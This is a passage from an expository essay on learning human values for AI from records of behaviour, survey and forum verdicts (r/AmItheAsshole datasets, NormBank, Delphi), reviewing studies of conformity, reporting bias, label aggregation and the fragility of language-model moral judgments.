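The best evidence on adults comes from an audit of Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or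 lingering for two minutes. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that its algorithm keeps people on the site longer, so users' behaviour favours it. But when asked, users rated the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for politics. These results fit the contrast between salad and chips better than they fit a general case against using behaviour as evidence.

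Stated preferences also have problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets by each user's answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The pool was small and the algorithm had picked half of it, so users may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Finally, users may want to see a tweet without morally approving of it, so the audit is only indirect evidence of what they endorse.

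Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, contrast revealed preferences with considered preferences, meaning the choices people would make if they had adequate information, better options and enough self-control. They add that some values don't correspond to any choice. Someone may care that public debate supports democracy, but no click on a feed shows this. Similarly, a passenger may think buses should have more priority seats, but nothing they do on the bus will show it.

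### Conformity to a misread majority

Temptation can't explain the Saudi husbands' behaviour. In the national survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 43% of the men said their wife was working, nearly always from home. Only 4% had a wife working outside the home. If a researcher treats that 4% as a record of free choices, the formula gives ln(0.04 / 0.96) ≈ −3.2, a strong preference against outside work. Yet 82% of the men supported women's right to work outside the home. Half of the men also saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported, so nobody could tell which. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the statement about women's work put support at 80%, so the men weren't simply giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

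The experiment in Riyadh is close to a direct test of the formula. The 500 men sat in sessions of about 30 with others from their own area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. Of these men, 87% supported women's right to work outside the home, and about three-quarters underestimated support in their own session. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half the true figure. Of the informed men, 32% chose the job-matching service, compared with 23% of the uninformed. With β = 1, the formula gives the value of the service relative to the gift card as −0.75 for the informed men and −1.21 for the uninformed. The two groups came from the same population and had the same spread of opinions, and differed only in what they knew about their neighbours.

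Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, so the information may have persuaded a few of them. But the effect was just as large among men who had already supported women's work, and it was absent among men who hadn't underestimated their neighbours' support for it. Both results suggest that the information changed what the men believed about others.

Three to five months after the session, 6% of the uninformed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, and 1% had been to an interview for one. Among the informed men's wives, these shares were 10 and 5 percentage points higher, respectively. The sample was too small to show whether more of them were working. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between telephoning from home and a better-paid version of the job in shopping malls. The malls were chosen by 18% of the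 women who had not been told the 82% figure, and the share was 15 points higher among those who learned it before choosing.

Misperceptions were largest among men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. A man who doesn't discuss it has to judge his neighbours' views mainly by their conduct, and he can easily see that few of their wives go out to work. He may well conclude that the neighbours disapprove of it, which is the same mistaken inference that the formula produces. If his own wife then stays out of work because of it, other men have more evidence for the same mistake.

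### What people write about

Language models mostly learn about conduct from written accounts of it. This creates another gap, because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) named this mismatch "reporting bias". One of its illustrations is that murder appears in text far more often than exhaling, which writers seldom mention because readers take it for granted.

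The distortion can be large even when every account is true. In another invented example, passengers ask for a seat 10,000 times, and somebody gives one up 9,500 times. People post online about one in 1,000 of these successes and one in 20 of the refusals. That makes about 10 posts about kindness and 25 about rudeness, so over 70% of the posts describe something that happened 5% of the time. Moral tales have a similar bias towards rules that children break. Neither collection accurately shows how often passengers give up their seats, and adding more posts of the same kind wouldn't correct the bias.

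A bus company's own log would avoid this problem, but not the problems of temptation and conformity. A model trained on ordinary web text has all three, because people choose which events to write about, and those events still show the conduct of tempted and conforming people.

### How practice shapes approval

People judge what is right partly by what is common, and to that extent practice helps to produce approval. These objections instead treat approval as fixed and conduct as a more or less reliable sign of it. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of commonness in nine experiments in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. In the basic set-up, described in Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), participants watched others play a game in which each player received money and either invested it for the group's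 benefit or kept it. They rated investing as more moral than keeping, but they rated either choice as more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made it. *Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality*, with 905 participants, found that people also judged the same unequal payoffs less harshly when a common action produced them.

People seem to link what is common with what is moral partly automatically. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found a strong association between "common" and "moral" in a test that measures how readily people connect two ideas. Their participants also inferred how common a behaviour was from whether people approved of it, and vice versa, and confused frequency with approval when recalling what they had read. In five studies with 629 children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian traced this habit to how people explain regularities.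 For example, people asked why roses are given on Valentine's Day tend to cite something about roses, such as their beauty, rather than the history of the custom. That explanation makes giving roses seem like a good thing to do.

Children make the inference more strictly. Roberts, Gelman and Ho introduced participants to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and then to individuals who broke with their group's habits, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' usual toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children between 4 and 13 thought this was bad. The tendency weakened with age, and adults didn't share it. This doesn't contradict the results from the money game, because adults may accept departures from a harmless custom and still judge selfishness less harshly when everyone is selfish.

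Learning how common an act is can change people's own moral judgment of it or their belief about how others judge it, and the difference matters. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*. Participants rated acts such as cheating on a test or stealing a colleague's lunch, then learned that either 80% or 20% of the people in the scene were doing it, and rated the acts again. The table pools five studies and gives the average change as an effect size in standard deviations.

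| What participants rated | Told that 80% do it | Told that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that an act was common greatly changed participants' beliefs about whether others approved of it, but barely changed their own endorsement. Pluralistic ignorance could begin this way, with everyone seeing a practice, assuming that others approve of it, and still privately disapproving.

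Other researchers did find an effect on people's own views. Participants in a study by Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) rated health behaviours as more moral the more common they were in their own racial group. The studies probably disagree partly because some participants' opinions were more settled. Deutchman and colleagues used familiar kinds of wrongdoing, on which most adults have already made up their minds, whereas the money game was new to its audience. Even in their data, information about how common a behaviour was changed personal judgments more for conventions than for harmful acts. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports the link in survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated conduct such as cheating on taxes. But people who excuse tax cheating may also assume that everybody does it, so the survey can't show which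 belief came first.

On this evidence, records of behaviour should be the most reliable guide to what people endorse in the case of conventions, such as which side of an escalator to stand on, where the main reason to follow a practice is that it is common. They should be least reliable for harmful acts, which people still condemn even when they are common.

### Expected, okay, unexpected

If people confuse what is common with what is approved, a dataset built from their judgments about norms can contain the same confusion. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collected about 155,000 judgments on behaviour in 129 settings, such as buses. Annotators received a setting and a behaviour and supplied the circumstances in which the behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". For example, it is normal for a customer to drink coffee in a café, but not for a barista to drink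 it while working. A waiter may drink soda, and people may drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while serving tables. These circumstances restore much of the context that a comic strip omits.

The researchers wanted annotators to describe observable social life, not to pass moral judgment. Delphi's developers also call their system descriptive. However, nobody observed the behaviour directly. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, proposed many of the roles and behaviours, and crowdworkers in the United States supplied the circumstances from what they knew or imagined. The entries are therefore beliefs about how people behave, closer to Bicchieri's empirical expectations than to a record of conduct.

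The labels aren't purely empirical expectations either. The instructions define "expected" as required by duty or anticipated with high probability, and "unexpected" as forbidden, taboo or otherwise very improbable. On the invented bus, 70% of passengers stay seated and 90% think they should stand. An annotator could defend either label for staying seated, because it is probable but breaks a rule that nearly everyone accepts. The label used to train a model doesn't indicate which sense the annotator had in mind.

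Other annotators checked a sample and, by majority vote, judged only about half of the entries fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in background. One annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year and marked the custom as normal, while another, unfamiliar with it, marked it as unexpected. The second annotator was mistaken about a fact, so this split is not a finding in the way it could be in an opinion poll. A record of what Cambodians do at New Year would have settled it.

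### From "is" to "ought"

Inferring values from behaviour is open to an objection of principle even when the record is perfect, free of temptation and misread majorities. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that a machine which takes its ethics from observed human behaviour or attitudes commits the naturalistic fallacy, deriving an "ought" from an "is". However many observations show that most passengers stay seated, they do not entail that a passenger ought to stay seated, or that a robot should advise it, without a further premise about what is right.

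They still see a use for observation. In their hybrid approach, designers start with ethical principles and derive, from each principle and each planned action, a factual statement that must be true for the action to be permissible. Observation then establishes whether the statement is true. For example, a principle might permit an action only if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone with the same reasons did the same, and data on how people behave could help show whether it would.

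Defenders of learning from conduct can reply that they treat conduct as evidence of values, not as the definition of values. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever doesn't think that the fever is the infection. The noisy-choice formula already includes this distinction, because it allows people to act against R. This reply answers the charge of fallacy as long as the defender also states the missing premise, for instance that a machine ought to respect what people value. That premise is an ethical claim, and nobody can derive it from the log alone.

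A harder problem for the reply is that conduct is evidence of values only given an assumption about how people err. The formula fits the bus log equally well if β is positive and passengers value sitting, or if β is negative and they value standing but systematically fail to do it. Few people would believe the second explanation about bus seats, but something like it is true of the guest with the potato chips. To tell the two explanations apart, we need outside knowledge, such as the guest's regret or the opinions that Saudi husbands gave in private.

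Such opinions are facts too. The fact that 82% of men support women's right to work doesn't entail that they are correct, just as a magazine's decision to teach children to share doesn't prove that sharing is right. A developer who learns from teaching texts, surveys or case verdicts needs the same kind of ethical premise as one who learns from records of conduct, so the is-ought objection gives no reason to prefer those sources.

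## Forum judgments as training data

Case verdicts record what people think of particular acts, whereas a bus log shows only that a passenger stayed in his seat, not whether anyone minded. AI researchers have taken a great many of these verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute they were involved in and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) puts the forum's audience at 2.8 million visitors a week.

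The forum's stories include the excuses and complications that *Goofus and Gallant* leaves out, and unpaid volunteers judge them. How much of this detail and judgment reaches a model depends on how researchers turn a thread into a label. Several well-known datasets built from the forum don't use its verdicts.

### From thread to label

The poster writes a title beginning with "AITA" ("am I the asshole") for something already done or "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") for something planned, then tells the story. The other party normally does not give their side. Readers comment, and the forum asks them to include a code for who is at fault. The readers have no written rule to apply. The shares in the table come from a sample of threads in Scruples, the corpus that Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built from the forum.

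| Code | Who is at fault | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | The other party | 54.4% |
| YTA | The poster | 29.8% |
| NAH | Nobody | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everybody | 4.8% |
| INFO | The reader needs more information | 2.1% |

Only codes in direct replies to the post count towards the verdict. Readers can also vote comments up or down, but Chen and colleagues ignored these votes when counting opinions, partly because votes tend to go to the side that is already winning.

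Scruples covers threads from November 2018 to April 2019. A program searched each direct reply for a code, counted the codes, and made the most frequent one the label. Posters sometimes edit their story after reading the replies, so the researchers used the original text, which a bot on the forum saves. The dataset has 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments. In one anecdote, a poster shut the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak, and a friend thought this was rude. All seven counted comments blamed the salesman, so the label is "other".

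The median anecdote has eight comments. If 60% of the forum's readers would blame a poster, and eight readers picked at random comment, there is a 17% chance that most of them clear the poster and a 23% chance of a tie. For disputes that divide people, the label on a short thread therefore often depends on which readers happened to comment.

### What a split vote loses

Longer threads avoid that problem, but a researcher who keeps only the winning side still loses information. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the poster called a friend fat after the friend had called the poster a twig. The researchers pooled the codes into two verdicts, "at fault" (YTA and ESH) and "not at fault" (NTA and NAH), and dropped INFO. The result was 54% to 46% against the poster. They also had a language model classify how certain each commenter sounded. Only 39% of those who blamed the poster sounded certain,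 against 90% of those who didn't. Combining the verdict and certainty figures divides the commenters into four groups.

| Verdict | Certain | Not certain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fault | 21% | 33% | 54% |
| Not at fault | 41% | 5% | 46% |

The single label for this thread is "at fault", but the largest group of people were certain that the poster had done nothing wrong. They outnumbered those who were certain that the poster was at fault by two to one. Their certainty doesn't make them right, but a developer would want to know about this split before training a model to condemn the poster.

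Training on the single label makes the problem worse by pushing the model to be as confident about this thread as about a unanimous one. With the usual penalty of −ln p, a model that gives "at fault" a probability of 0.54 has a penalty of 0.62, while one that gives it 0.95 has a penalty of only 0.05. If every comment counts as a separate label, the average penalty is lowest at 0.54, just as it was lowest at 0.7 when seven in ten annotators agreed.

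The choice of which codes to pool can also reverse the verdict drawn from the same votes. In a hypothetical thread, 45% of commenters choose NTA, 35% YTA and 20% ESH. Under the Scruples rule, the most frequent code wins, so the verdict is NTA. The two-way rule adds YTA and ESH together, so the poster is judged at fault by 55% to 45%.

Lourie and colleagues wanted models to predict the whole distribution of votes. They pointed out that an ordinary classifier's output doesn't distinguish a divided community from an uncertain prediction. A probability of 0.5 could mean that half of the readers will blame the poster, or that all of them will agree but the model can't predict which way. Their alternative gives each code j a positive number αⱼ. The predicted share of votes for that code is αⱼ divided by the sum of all the α's, and a larger sum means a firmer prediction. With two codes, values of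 50 and 50 mean that the vote will almost certainly be close to even. Values of 0.1 and 0.1 also give each code an expected share of one half, but mean that the vote will probably be lopsided in an unknown direction.

Training on vote shares instead of single labels helped a little, lowering the average penalty of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model similar to BERT, from 1.043 to 1.027. Lourie and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would score 0.735. A model that ignored the story and always predicted the overall shares in the first table would score roughly 1.13, so RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and a perfect predictor. Its main difficulty was following the stories. Later models follow them far better, but a single label still doesn't show whether the voters were split.

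### Rules written by crowd workers

Other datasets use the forum's topics but not its verdicts. Dilemmas, the second part of Scruples, contains 10,000 pairs of acts, most of them short phrases from post titles. Five crowdworkers chose the less ethical act in each pair. All five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. These comparisons give some idea of how serious an act is, which the labels on *Goofus and Gallant* don't. But the workers didn't see the story behind each phrase, so they couldn't know how loud the toddler was or whether the roommate hated parsley. The researchers also selected workers by how well they agreed with other workers, which excludes careless people but probably also some who are careful and have unusual views.

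*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) goes further towards text that teaches norms. It uses 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 30,000 were titles from r/AmItheAsshole and 32,000 were titles from a confessions forum. Another 12,000 were headlines from *Dear Abby*, an American advice column, without the columnist's answers, and the remaining 30,000 came from a collection of very short stories. Crowdworkers wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that each situation brought to mind, 292,000 in all. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge".

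The instructions told workers to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without a description of the situation and apply to more than one case. Forbes and colleagues' example of an overly specific rule was that it is rude not to share macaroni cheese with a younger brother. Workers therefore turned disputes into ten-word rules that could appear in a children's magazine. The corpus is usually grouped with descriptive data because ordinary people wrote it. But they wrote it as instruction, so their rules, like moral tales, tend to lack exceptions.

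The rules that workers wrote about forum disputes tend to take one side. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) required rules supporting both sides of disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, but most of the situations had rules for only one, so the missing rules were created by replacing judgment words with their opposites. The imbalance is partly deliberate, because Forbes and colleagues had asked workers not to write a rule and then simply invert it. Because of the imbalance, a thread split 54 to 46 can enter the corpus as a rule with no sign of an opposing view.

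Workers then rated the rules and the acts in them. Besides the agreement score, the ratings cover whether the act is legal and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. Forbes and colleagues treat cultural pressure as a measure of descriptive norms. It is closer to an injunctive norm as Cialdini and colleagues define the term, since the pressure comes from other people's approval and disapproval. The ratings are still useful because they separate acts that workers consider good or bad but optional from acts that are morally neutral but expected.

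The table shows that some datasets keep little of a forum thread. Moral Stories has no direct link to the forum, but its writers started from rules in Social Chemistry 101.

| Dataset | What it takes from the forum | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Scruples, anecdotes | Title, full story and votes | Forum readers |
| Scruples, Dilemmas | A phrase from the title | Crowdworkers |
| Social Chemistry 101 | The title | Crowdworkers |
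| Moral Stories | Nothing directly | Crowdworkers |

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Anyone could type in an act and receive a short moral verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they made it by fine-tuning a language model of about 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million judgments introduced earlier. Delphi could account for context to some extent. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong. On Norm Bank items it hadn't seen, it gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3. As with BERT and the comic strip, the test items resembled the training items, so the score mainly shows that the judgments were consistent enough to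 learn.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) lists the sources of the Norm Bank: the ETHICS benchmark, Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories, the Dilemmas from Scruples and a set of social media posts rated for offensiveness. All of them drew at least partly on Reddit. However, a press report in the AI Incident Database notes that Delphi's data took situations from the forums and from *Dear Abby*, but not the replies. Reddit users thus supplied many of the topics, while the judgments came largely from crowdworkers. The common complaint that Delphi learned its morals from Reddit, which Al Nahian and colleagues repeated in milder form, is therefore only partly right.

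Some of those judgments were not moral. Talat and colleagues point to Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", and to its advice that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee. The first is a health warning and the second a religious rule, but nothing in the answers distinguishes them from a moral judgment about cruelty.

The launch went badly. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* says that the system was first billed as a "moral machine" and that visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Less serious oddities also circulated, such as its judgment that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything. The public went on to submit over four million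 queries, and the institute replaced the model with an improved one, Delphi+.

Other researchers used Delphi to steer reinforcement learning agents in text games towards acceptable conduct, much as the comic-strip classifier had done, and another group used it to help detect unsafe dialogue. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, presented the project as an experiment. Researchers can apply for the Norm Bank through a form and ask the lead author for the model.

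### Does Delphi describe or prescribe?

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning that it predicts what people would say about an act and doesn't establish moral truths. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed working from people's moral judgments to general principles. In 1971 he added constraints in the other direction, so that a theory of justice can overrule a widely held belief. Delphi works only from judgments, which Jiang and colleagues present as a first step. Rawls's 1951 proposal also called for the considered judgments of competent people, a stricter standard than crowd work usually meets.

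Talat and colleagues reply that Delphi's outputs are prescriptive whether or not its makers intend them to be. They argue that a moral judgment is a claim about how people ought to act, and that Delphi produces moral judgments on whatever anyone types in.

The premise about moral judgments is hard to dispute when somebody asserts one. A neighbour who calls an act rude is criticising it. But "most annotators would call this rude" is a statement about annotators, and it can be true even if there is nothing wrong with the act. So the argument depends on whether Delphi made judgments or reported them. Its answers took the form "It's rude", with no indication of whose opinion this was or how many people shared it, so a visitor could not tell which it was doing. Talat and colleagues add that three of Delphi's developers had marked some of its outputs, including health advice, as approximately correct.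 If the only standard were what annotators would say, the developers' own opinion of the answers would be irrelevant. Talat and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about Delphi as it was released.

They extend their conclusion to predictive models of morality in general, which goes too far. A model trained on Scruples to predict vote shares could predict that 46% of readers would find no fault, leaving the poster free to side with either group. Lourie and colleagues distinguish between deciding which norms to build into a system, which people have to do, and anticipating a community's norms, which a system may need to do. The claim that a model is only descriptive holds if the model just anticipates norms, but not once somebody uses its predictions to steer an agent. A game-playing agent that avoids whatever Delphi labels wrong is following majority opinion because whoever set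 it up decided that it should.

A related objection concerns diversity, which Jiang and colleagues count among the strengths of their data. Conflicting judgments are a finding in a survey, but Talat and colleagues argue that they are contradictions in a system that has to return one answer, so diversity can't be a strength for both purposes. This objection also applies to Delphi, but not to a model that reports the share of people who made each judgment.

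Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. They see ethics as a continuing public argument in which people sometimes dissent from accepted norms and change them, and they say an average of opinions at one moment can't replace that argument. They are right, but a record of opinion doesn't have to replace it. Their objection is also stronger against the labels than against the threads, because commenters usually give reasons that appeal to particular values, and a dataset that keeps only the labels discards those reasons.

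Their remaining worry is that nobody can be held responsible for Delphi's judgments. Jiang and colleagues address a slightly different question when they say that leaving morality out of AI systems isn't neutral, because these systems already screen job applicants and drive cars. That is a good reason for a system to anticipate what people will object to, but it doesn't justify giving the system's verdicts any authority.

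### Who the judges are

Any description of moral opinion depends on whose opinions were collected. Talat and colleagues report that the crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank's sources were overwhelmingly white and American, as far as their demographics are known, and that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. Readers of r/AmItheAsshole, however, seem to be mostly women. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole*, identified 105,376 users who had stated their gender and age in their own posts, often in a short form such as "F29". Of these, 69% were women, and the median year of birth was 1998. Women wrote 81% of the 126,716 comments they analysed, and the median commenter was 26. Most users never disclose these details, so the forum's true make-up could differ.

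Hou and colleagues tested whether readers are more lenient towards people like themselves. They adjusted for the topic, length and popularity of the post, and for the gender and age of both people. Readers were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. This effect was 5.4 points in disputes between a man and a woman, and disappeared when both parties were of the same gender. Closeness in age had a smaller effect, which faded among older readers. It added about one point each time the ratio between the two ages narrowed by a factor of 1.5.

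If 81% of readers are women, a woman in a dispute with a man shares her gender with 81% of readers, and the man with only 19%. On its own, a same-gender leniency of 5.4 points would give the woman an advantage of about 3.4 points in the vote, enough to reverse the label on a close thread but not on most others. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 causal analysis by Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, which found that the forum's judgments are not biased by gender. The findings may be compatible, because that analysis didn't account for who was judging, and other differences could offset one of this size.

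Readers choose which posts to comment on, so women may be especially likely to comment on another woman's post when they agree with her. Commenters who have been in a similar position may also be more lenient because they notice something that other readers miss. The data can't separate these explanations, but under any of them the verdict depends partly on who comments.

### Readers who can see the score

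A poll is less informative if the respondents have heard one another's answers, and readers of a forum thread can see earlier comments. Chen and colleagues tested how much such information affects people's judgments. They chose 135 disputes from the forum, deliberately including many that had divided its readers, and recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each participant judged two disputes and stated how confident they were. Some then learned how the forum's verdicts had divided, how certain each side had sounded, or both, while a control group picked a topic for the dispute instead. Everyone then judged again, having seen none of the forum's arguments.

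The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the participant switched verdict or became less confident. They counted it as strengthened if the verdict stayed the same and confidence rose, which was possible only for participants who hadn't started at maximum confidence.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
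| How the verdicts divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

When participants saw only how the verdicts had divided, 27.3% of those in the minority weakened their judgment, against 7.9% of those in the majority. People in the majority were also more likely to become surer. If readers of a live thread react in the same way, later commenters will move towards the early verdicts, and a 70 to 30 vote may have started out closer. A thousand comments would then contain much less independent opinion than a thousand separate judgments. Participants saw percentages and icons, whereas forum users read comments and arguments, so the size of the effect on the forum is uncertain.

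The same experiment offers a rough check on whether people outside the forum agree with it. There appears to be no published comparison of the forum's verdicts with those of a representative sample of any population. But Chen and colleagues' participants gave a first verdict before they saw any information about the forum's votes. In the group that saw only how the verdicts had divided, the weakening rates for the minority (27.3%), the majority (7.9%) and everyone (15.9%) fit together only if about 41% of judgments were on the forum's minority side:

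(15.9 − 7.9) / (27.3 − 7.9) ≈ 0.41

On the forum, the minority side averaged 34% across the 135 disputes. Participants who judged as forum readers do would therefore have sided with the forum's minority about 34% of the time, and participants whose views were unrelated to the forum's would have done so about half the time. The participants' actual rate was roughly midway between these.

Half the participants were men and their average age was 38.7, so they were probably older and more often male than the forum's readers. But they were also volunteers on a survey site, mostly from English-speaking countries. The disputes were unusually divisive, and agreement would surely be higher on ordinary threads. For close cases, though, the forum's majority seems a weak guide to what other people think.

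### The same dispute told differently

All these judges, on the forum and off it, heard only the poster's side. Across seven million verdicts from the forum up to April 2020, 59% cleared the poster and 36% did not. Perhaps people mostly post when they are in the right, or tell the story in their own favour. A label on such a thread reflects how the poster described the act as well as the act itself.

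*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) shows that a model's verdict on a conflict can depend on how the story is told. A language model rewrote 2,939 posts from early 2025 without changing the underlying conflicts, and four other models, all since superseded, judged each version. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than changed when the models judged the same text twice. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, and verdicts against the other party changed least often.

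In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine often gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, adding a line of self-defence made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. People may react to defensiveness the same way, but the study didn't test them.

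The format of the question mattered even more. Asking for an explanation before the verdict rather than after changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. When the models received only the story, with no instruction to judge, they mostly offered support and practical advice. The share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, although the researchers had to infer these verdicts from free text, which human annotators found hard to do consistently. The forum also asks its readers to choose a verdict from a fixed set of codes, and some readers might not have blamed anybody if a friend had asked them in conversation.

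## Written rules and the decisions made under them

Moderators, landlords and judges, unlike the readers of r/AmItheAsshole, usually have a written rule to apply, so they decide cases under a text that teaches the norm. A developer who wants a model to enforce a code of conduct could train it on the code or on past decisions under it. The choice matters little if the code and the decisions encode the same norm.

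In another, cheaper method, annotators report only facts and a program applies the rule. For example, if an annotator marks a photographed dog as large and the building bans large dogs, the program records a violation. In theory, this gives the same answer as asking the annotator whether the dog breaks the rule.

### Four invented codes

In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether it does. They wrote four short codes modelled on real ones. Each code lists three features, any one of which counts as a violation.

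| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations when a program applied the code |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress | High skin exposure; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Apartment pets | Large; badly groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
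| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code. For each item, a fact group of twenty online workers said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that a rule existed. A program counted a violation if a worker had said yes to any feature. A judging group of twenty other workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

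The program found more violations than the judging group under all four codes. The last column of the table gives the average difference in the share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation". The average absolute difference is about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and pets. This is partly noise, because with 20 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 13 points on an item that splits people evenly, and about 8 points on one where a tenth see a violation. The signed differences in the table are better evidence, because chance differences cancel out over 2,000 items.

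The groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference, so chance alone could explain the result for comments. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the fact group dissented, the groups differed significantly on 63%. The labelling method therefore matters most in close cases, which people are also most likely to dispute.

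Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating the judging group's answers as correct. The classifiers trained on the fact group's labels were less accurate and more often flagged violations where the judges had found none. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40% label noise (wrong labels) or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data.

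The loss is predictable, because a classifier's probabilities tend towards the proportions of the labels in its training data. Suppose that 58% of the fact group's labels for a dog amount to a violation, compared with 42% of the judging group's. Classifiers trained on the two sets of labels would then tend to classify similar dogs in opposite ways.

A classifier trained on the judging group's labels has an advantage when it is tested on how well it matches that group. The experiment shows that the gap persists after training, but it doesn't show that the direct judgments are correct. The direct judgments are the better target for a landlord who wants decisions that tenants would recognise as fair, but a school kitchen that has to keep sugar below a medical limit may prefer the literal rule.

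### Why direct judgments are more lenient

Part of the gap could come from the way the program combines answers. Imagine a dog that a fifth of people would call large, a fifth badly groomed and a fifth aggressive. If these opinions are independent, the share of the fact group who say yes at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488

Nearly half of the labels then record a violation, although four people in five reject each charge. Someone in the judging group might consider the dog as a whole and decide that it is fine. If only a fifth of that group found a violation, the gap between the two rates would be 29 percentage points, even though both groups saw the dog the same way.

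Across the four codes, the judging group reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the fact group, so some of the gap arises before the program combines the answers. Combining them can then widen the gap. For example, if knowing the rule lowers the chance of reporting each of three features from 0.20 to 0.15, the share of violations falls from about 0.488 (1 − 0.80³) to about 0.386 (1 − 0.85³), so a five-point difference on each feature becomes a difference of about ten points in the verdict.

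The judging group marked features as reasons for a verdict they had just given, so some people may have denied that a dog was large to be consistent. Balagopalan and colleagues checked for this by asking some participants about the features first, and the rate of violations didn't change significantly. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference either. They also told a fact group what the description was for, such as that the clothes should suit an office or school. A gap remained, so missing context can't be the whole explanation.

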